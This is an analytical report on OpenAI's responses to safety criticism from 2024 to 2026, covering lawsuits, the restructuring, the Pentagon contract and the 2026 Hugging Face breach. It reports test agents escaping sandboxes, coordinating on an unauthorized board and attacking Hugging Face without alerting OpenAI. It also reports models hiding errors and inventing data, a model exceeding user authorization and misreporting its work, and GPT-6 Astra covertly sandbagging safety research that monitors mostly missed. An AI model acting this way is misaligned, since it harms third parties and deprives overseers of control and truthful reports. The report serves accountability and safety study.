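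Automatically ending a conversation is the most contentious of the family's demands. It stops the chatbot from giving dangerous information, but it may also leave a suicidal person alone in a crisis. In an amended complaint of October 2025, the Raines alleged that before Adam's death OpenAI had twice weakened its suicide safeguards, including a rule that ended conversations about suicide, to increase engagement. If a court finds this true, it would be much stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the sycophantic update, because OpenAI released that update without recognizing the fault.

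The lawsuits continued despite the protections. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing the Raines, also filed the December suit, which alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's paranoid delusions before he killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. California's courts have combined many cases about GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families were still pursuing their cases there in December 2026.

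Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed their own complaints on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyze those eight complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and treat sycophancy as a way to keep people using the product. They also say that the company collects children's data without proper consent or doing enough to find out who is a child, more than eight months after it reported having age prediction in most markets. These are allegations, and the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one argument than to eight independent findings. California's separate suit that November concerned the Hugging Face break-in.

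### Pressure from users and pressure from safety critics

In April 2025, users and safety critics both objected to ChatGPT's flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. In August, many subscribers demanded the return of a model that critics considered sycophantic, and OpenAI agreed within days. Both reversals are signs that the company listens, but only the first made ChatGPT safer.

A company that only followed its customers' wishes would have acted much as OpenAI did in April and August, so the April rollback is weak evidence that OpenAI is sensitive to safety criticism in particular. Leaving GPT-4o switched off in August would have been better evidence, because critics wanted it and many paying users opposed it. The teen protections are closer to such a decision, since they restrict some users and can inconvenience adults whose age OpenAI gets wrong. But they followed a wrongful-death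 suit, and age prediction also helped the company prepare a less restricted product for adults.

Most users who disliked GPT-4o's manner could switch to another model without complaining, while those attached to it had a strong reason to organize. People harmed by a flattering chatbot may not see it as harmful, so complaints and cancellations are a much better guide to some safety problems than to others.

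### The amended Pentagon contract

OpenAI made another quick reversal in early 2026, when customers and critics again wanted the same thing. On Friday 27 February, it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, hours after Anthropic had refused to accept unconditional military use of its models. The contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but critics thought this still left room for mass surveillance. Employees publicly questioned the deal, and some users switched to Anthropic's Claude, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). On Monday 2 March, OpenAI updated *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) with wording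 that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared the next day. The Intercept (2026) still doubted that OpenAI would be willing to resist the government, and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for dispute about surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental. OpenAI gave up little by adding the clauses, because it kept the contract and the Pentagon had already said it had no plans for mass domestic surveillance.

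## The plan to become a for-profit company, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and in October it completed a different restructuring that left the nonprofit with authority over safety. OpenAI gave up little by adding clauses to the Pentagon contract, but tens of billions of dollars of investment depended on the restructuring. OpenAI was also negotiating with two attorneys general who could take it to court, so it is hard to tell how much influence the critics had.

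### What the nonprofit stood to lose

From 2019, the nonprofit's board directly oversaw the commercial company, including its decisions about developing and releasing models. The directors' legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so they could block a profitable release if they thought it was too dangerous.

Under the December plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

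Critics saw this as a safety problem because nobody outside the business could then have stopped a release. The board of a public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh the public's interests against its shareholders', according to an article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University. The attorneys general, who have oversight because they supervise charities, would also have lost most of it. Only shareholders could have sued if the company had neglected its public purpose.

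The cap on investors' profits mainly determined who would receive the money from AGI. It also mattered somewhat for safety, because investors who had reached their cap would gain nothing more from a faster or riskier launch. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied by 2025, so outsiders cannot calculate what the nonprofit lost when the caps ended. The table uses an invented cap and assumes that the nonprofit would have received about 2 percent (its reported stake in 2023) of the first $1 trillion of shareholder returns and everything above that. The last column shows the 26 percent stake that the nonprofit eventually got.

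| Total returns | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better without the cap if returns are below about $1.3 trillion, and much worse if they are higher. OpenAI had designed the cap for those higher returns, in case AGI made its owners extraordinarily rich.

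OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company because it needed capital from investors who wanted ordinary shares. These investors had also reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control after its board briefly fired Altman in 2023.

### State reviews and open letters

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after reading news of the plan, more than two months before OpenAI announced the details. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company to examine the deal. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, also investigated, because OpenAI holds charitable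 assets in his state.

In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and Nobel laureates sent the two attorneys general an open letter. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would break a special duty to the public and pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to OpenAI's charitable purpose, Fortune reported. They asked the attorneys general to halt the restructuring, demand more information and keep the nonprofit in charge. They also quoted OpenAI's leaders, who had stressed the importance of these safeguards in 2023. The attorneys general had legal power over the deal, so the signatories did not have to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

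A second campaign, EyesOnOpenAI, brought together more than 50 civic, labor and philanthropic groups, most of them concerned with who would control the charity's assets. They met Bonta in May and wrote to him in June, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. They argued, among other things, that if the same people run a charity and its business, outsiders cannot tell whose interests those people are serving.

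### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and then profiting from it. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm and had attached no conditions to his donations. They said he had left after the other founders refused to give him control, and was now trying to sabotage a competitor to his company, xAI.

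The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued too late was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding, Fortune (2026) reported.

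### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, a little over four months after announcing the plan, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, including ordinary shares with no limit on investors' returns.

The new plan did not satisfy critics. The Center for AI Safety warned that it might not preserve any of the safeguards they had wanted to keep. The nonprofit could appoint and remove the corporation's directors, but it would no longer directly oversee decisions about models, and those directors would have to balance the mission against profit. When the Tech Oversight Project (2025) announced the OpenAI Files a month later, it still listed the loss of the profit cap and of the nonprofit's managerial control among the dangers.

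The May announcement said little about what "control" would mean. The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating the answer.

### The terms of October 2025

Under the final terms, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the new corporation, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October valuation of about $500 billion would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. By the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and share rights were together worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

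The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors. Press reports sometimes treat its 26 percent financial stake as the measure of that control. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), both leaders of EyesOnOpenAI, note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the entire stake and keep this right. They also complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit had received fair value. Moelis analyzed the deal for Delaware, but Jennings's office has not published a valuation. California accepted the price partly because OpenAI assured it that the price was fair.

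Bonta set out his conditions in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI cannot end without the state's consent. Those with the most bearing on safety are:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had created in 2024, stays with the nonprofit. It has an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions.
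- The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board, but can attend its meetings and see its information.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit decides.
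- The corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the corporation's mission.

The power to halt a release matters because OpenAI can loosen the Preparedness Framework, which sets those thresholds.

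The agreement also has weaknesses. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. If every share carries one vote, investors other than the Foundation hold 74 percent of the votes and could remove directors without its support, but the holders of about nine-tenths of those investors' shares would have to agree. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

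A larger problem is that nearly all the same people sit on both boards. A director who approves a launch for the corporation may also decide, for the nonprofit, whether to dismiss the directors who approved it. The memorandum's main remedy is to require annual training on the two sets of duties. OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what other safeguards would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

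The critics recovered part of what the December plan would have removed.

| What critics wanted to keep | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the business | None | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | No | Only on safety and security |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Almost none | Yes, over the nonprofit and the conditions |
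| Cap on investors' profits | Not mentioned | Abolished |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and to help it | Not mentioned | Kept, as part of the OpenAI Charter |

The last promise comes from the Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles. The corporation must use the Charter as its guide, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

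The loss on AGI is the most serious. OpenAI had said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded them. The nonprofit could therefore have kept AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity. Now it can intervene only through the safety committee and its power over directors. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That is a fair summary, because OpenAI gave up a great deal of what it had proposed but still ended with far fewer restrictions than it had before.

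### Why OpenAI gave way

The order of events suggests that regulators mattered more than critics. Jennings began her review about six months before the open letter. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), which puts the start in the spring of 2024, about a year before he met EyesOnOpenAI. The coalition probably influenced the course of his investigation more than its beginning, although it calls itself one of the driving forces behind the investigation.

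The two sides also gave overlapping explanations. Jennings's office wrote that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days after the reversal, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to serious deliberation, talks with both attorneys general and consultation with civic leaders. OpenAI had an obvious reason to credit the official it was writing to, but less reason to mention civic leaders, who were not necessarily its critics.

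In the settlement, OpenAI made concessions on all three of Jennings's stated aims, which were to put the safety mission first, keep the nonprofit in control and treat it fairly in the deal. Critics won no concessions on the profit cap or the governance of AGI, which were not among her stated aims.

Investors had strong reasons to resist the critics on those two points, since one limited their returns and the other could have stopped OpenAI from selling its most valuable product. Up to $30 billion in funding led by SoftBank depended on the restructuring, and Microsoft could veto changes to the structure. OpenAI could let the nonprofit keep safety powers and still give investors the uncapped shares they wanted.

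The attorneys general were probably the main reason OpenAI abandoned the plan. Its investors wanted the plan, and without the threat of state action, OpenAI would have had little reason to give it up. Critics gave the attorneys general legal arguments and public support, which may have made it easier for them to demand more.

The concession was still expensive. Under the earlier plan, the nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used. Raising that share to 26 percent cost other shareholders roughly $35 billion to $85 billion at the October valuation. No other concession to safety critics had cost nearly as much, but this one is weak evidence of sensitivity to criticism because officials could have blocked the deal.

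### Subpoenas to critics

While the attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI used the Musk case to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked for his group's communications about the restructuring, including those with journalists. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas unsettled other nonprofit leaders.

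Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. That was a reasonable question in a lawsuit that OpenAI regarded as a competitor's attack, and courts routinely allow such requests. But Musk's suit was not about SB 53, so messages about the law were unlikely to answer that question. Encode's brief also does not explain the demand to the Midas Project.

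Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledging that he might be risking his career. He warned against OpenAI becoming a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. His objection is significant because he was a senior employee whose job was to promote the mission.

The subpoenas are stronger evidence against OpenAI than its refusal to keep the profit cap. Keeping the cap could have driven away investors, but OpenAI could have asked its critics about Musk's funding without also seeking their messages about legislation. It was using the courts against groups that had no power to block its plan while it negotiated with officials who did. A small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena and may hesitate to criticize the company again.

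### The mission statement in the tax filing

Critics of the restructuring also point out that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, which was released in November 2025. Gioino reports that Ebrahim, the Tufts professor, argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it.

OpenAI says it only rephrased the mission. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal", it wrote when it announced the restructuring.

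Ebrahim's concern is less serious because the tax filing does not define the nonprofit's legal duties. The California memorandum refers instead to the mission in the certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged. Delaware describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The corporation's own certificate also includes the directors' duty on safety issues. The shorter wording leaves the public with a vaguer standard, and OpenAI could have kept the word without losing anything. But removing it weakened OpenAI's legal obligations much less than the end of direct nonprofit control did.

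### The first year under the agreement

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that his committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But Kolter did not say when the delays happened or how long they lasted. The committee had existed since 2024, so some of them may predate the agreement.

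In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on 20 conditions. It rated five as met and presumed eight more were met because no public evidence suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially breached and one partly met, and left the other three open. Outsiders could therefore confirm full compliance with only five of the 20. The contract setting out the committee's approval right was still secret, as was the agreement on what staff and resources the corporation would provide.

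The campaigners also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The attorneys general had given the nonprofit's committee the power to overrule the corporation. It makes sense for the corporation to do the safety research, since it builds the models, but the committee can hardly use its power well if it depends on the corporation's staff to tell it what has gone wrong.

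Other critics were harsher. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned web page published a year after the agreement, almost certainly comes from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. It quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own, and the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) shows that the coalition sent him such a letter. In the letter, the coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance was working.

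The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its best evidence concerns directors' business interests. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. D'Angelo was an original member of the Safety and Security Committee. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI can reply that the memorandum lets the corporation's board decide who counts as independent, and that Altman is the board's only member from management. Even so, directors who gain when OpenAI buys more chips have a conflict of interest in deciding whether it should slow down.

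The report card is less reliable about safety teams. It says OpenAI has dissolved four since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed before it, in 2024. OpenAI also disputes that it dissolved a third, Preparedness.

The coalition is also ungenerous about Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 but does not sit on the corporation's board. Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later advised the US government. The coalition calls his appointment a last-minute step and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI appointed him seven weeks before the deadline, and it could have satisfied the attorneys general with somebody much less worried about AI. Choosing him therefore went further than the agreement required, although the uproar over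 the break-in may have prompted it.

The appointment may not have fully satisfied California. The memorandum requires that a "current" nonprofit director serve only on the nonprofit's board. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing member off the corporation's board. Delaware required two directors who do not serve on both boards, and Christiano and Kolter meet that condition. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both.

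Bonta has continued to press the company. Aguilar and Bracy report that his office confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they do not say what it covers. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta sued both the Foundation and the corporation in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, and accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. In the agreement a year earlier, OpenAI had promised to give his office timely information about its operations.

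## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws. Some of them escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next four months OpenAI paused training twice, stopped the release of a new model and agreed to let outside researchers work inside the company. Delaying its newest models was a far bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than publishing a system card or withdrawing an update that users were mocking. The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI would still make sacrifices for safety in 2026, but the company may have been reacting to the accident more than to its critics.

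The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Agents often recognized that attacking a real company was outside their task and carried on anyway. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

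### The invitation to METR

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Eight days later it announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, would examine how the models had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood started work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. Their first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the data, and it invited them back in early August to answer them. A second draft noted that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a broader set of transcripts. This is a small but unusually clear example of OpenAI responding to criticism, because the investigators named a specific shortcoming and OpenAI supplied the extra data within about two weeks of the first visit, though no court or regulator is known to have asked for it. OpenAI spent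 staff time on the work in a busy period and provided roughly $400,000 in free use of its models, but METR took no payment.

OpenAI still controlled what the investigators could examine. It chose the period they covered, which ended on 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* recounts from the company's report that, over the following six days, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR did not investigate that breach or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it let METR print only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. METR wrote that, except where its report says so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting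 investigators had influenced some judgments during drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as METR's, according to Fortune (2026). The company disclosed that, before its models reached Hugging Face, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that they were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the first sign appeared weeks before the attack. OpenAI was therefore slow to respond to the first warning, although it acted quickly once another company had been harmed. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

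### The pause announced on 18 August

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed those jobs one by one. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check how the models behaved.

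The company cited the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Altman told TIME the decision was not about a single incident, and that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

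OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no dollar figure. The clearest known cost is the compute for the new monitoring. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If so, OpenAI is covering it itself in a year when it is burning tens of billions of dollars.

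The pause applied only to one stage of training, on models meant for release, which made it narrower than headlines about halted training suggested. OpenAI could still sell what it had already built. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with additional safeguards. The delay probably hurt OpenAI's research more than its sales.

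### Six more incidents and a second pause

In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment. *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes some of them, including cases where models hid errors and made up data. The framework cost OpenAI little to run, but the disclosures were embarrassing and could help anyone planning to sue. Since OpenAI wrote the framework and applies it to itself, outsiders cannot tell whether it disclosed every incident. Regular reports are still more useful than a single report after a disaster, because outsiders are more likely to notice if the company stops reporting.

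Four days later, OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. This pause was shorter than the one in August but also covered evaluation. The incident suggested that the August repairs had not fully worked, because OpenAI had spent weeks isolating its research systems from the internet. The company's readiness to stop was more encouraging, because limited internet access is a much smaller failure than an attack on another company.

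OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes what changed before training resumed. The company moved this work into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Some of these weaknesses resembled those from July, so OpenAI had good reason to look for them before restarting, and publishing them did not help its reputation.

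During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for the future, under which developers would have to produce safety-case documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The rule could be expensive, because a team that cannot make the argument has to leave its processors idle or use them for something else. In September, however, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it was not yet bound by the rule.

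### The halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had just released. The new model did not reliably stay within what users had authorized or reliably tell them what it had done. An agent with both faults might delete files without permission and then report that everything had gone as planned.

In 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is public evidence that the company can keep that promise even when it loses weeks of sales from its most advanced product line and gives rivals time to catch up. It had released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

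Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but did not think it should depend on the company alone. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI makes such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test it failed may not fix the underlying fault. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. By that standard the decision was the minimum to expect of OpenAI. It is still evidence about the company's priorities, because OpenAI had overruled its own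 testers before releasing the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

### OpenAI's report on its own model

On 4 November OpenAI published a damaging finding about its own product in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles when they used it for some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as research into making models more capable, but about 10 percent when it was described as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

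The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, for example, and OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly in many of these cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in keeping this problem quiet, because customers would learn that its best model might do poor work without reporting it. The problem also weakened OpenAI's safety strategy. The company had written in August that it expected models to do most of its security work soon, and the Superalignment team's 2023 plan had depended on an automated researcher that people could trust. Outsiders could not easily have discovered the problem, so OpenAI could have stayed silent with little risk of exposure. Outside pressure explains this disclosure less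 well than any of the others in 2026.

It also supported critics' concern that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, since OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed the behavior. Outside investigations are open to similar doubt. METR had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts too long for people to read, and Platformer quotes METR admitting that it could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

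### The embedded assessors

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On 22 September OpenAI published its principles for independent evaluations. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these gave developers time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and the right to request redactions.

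On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors, outside organizations that would work inside the company to test its models and safeguards.

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.
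- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior.

The terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September recommendation by AI governance researchers, gives a useful standard for the other terms. It appeared two months before OpenAI announced its program, so it was not written to make these terms look bad.

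| | GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, to systems, staff and documents | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter | One report from Transluce, two from Apollo |
| Disputes | A clear way to escalate them | Transluce can go to executives and to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

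OpenAI met the last recommendation and may meet the third while the pilots last. It fell furthest short on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that staff are valuable because they can point out what investigators have missed. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly is therefore unlikely to contact Apollo.

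OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Limiting access at first is reasonable because the assessors will see some of the company's most valuable secrets. But Altman's promise, made only two months earlier, included no such limits.

The restrictions on publication matter at least as much. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models in the July attack was internal, so Transluce could study a similar model but not publish the results. However, its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee will get information that has not first passed through the managers it is supposed to oversee.

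Several terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. Goodfire is a weaker check because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

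Mowshowitz's overall verdict is fair. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he considered Altman's promise unfulfilled. Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December, and the two sides plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. That assessment will be a better test, because OpenAI will have seen the assessors' initial findings and will have to decide whether to give them more access.

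### The risk-management paper of 18 November

Two days after naming the assessors, OpenAI set out its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. Each model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before it goes to customers. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

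That figure does not include the time OpenAI takes to give the order. In August, the company had said that teams had 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. Both intervals matter because the agents in July needed only hours to organize themselves. A fast switch is of little use if the monitors miss the problem, as they mostly did with Astra's poor work on safety research.

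The paper turned emergency measures into standing policy, which is the best sign so far that they will last. Working offline and reviewing each model more often will slow OpenAI down while the policy lasts. But OpenAI set the policy itself, and it has quietly loosened such rules before, including those on testing fine-tuned models in 2025.

### What critics said was still missing

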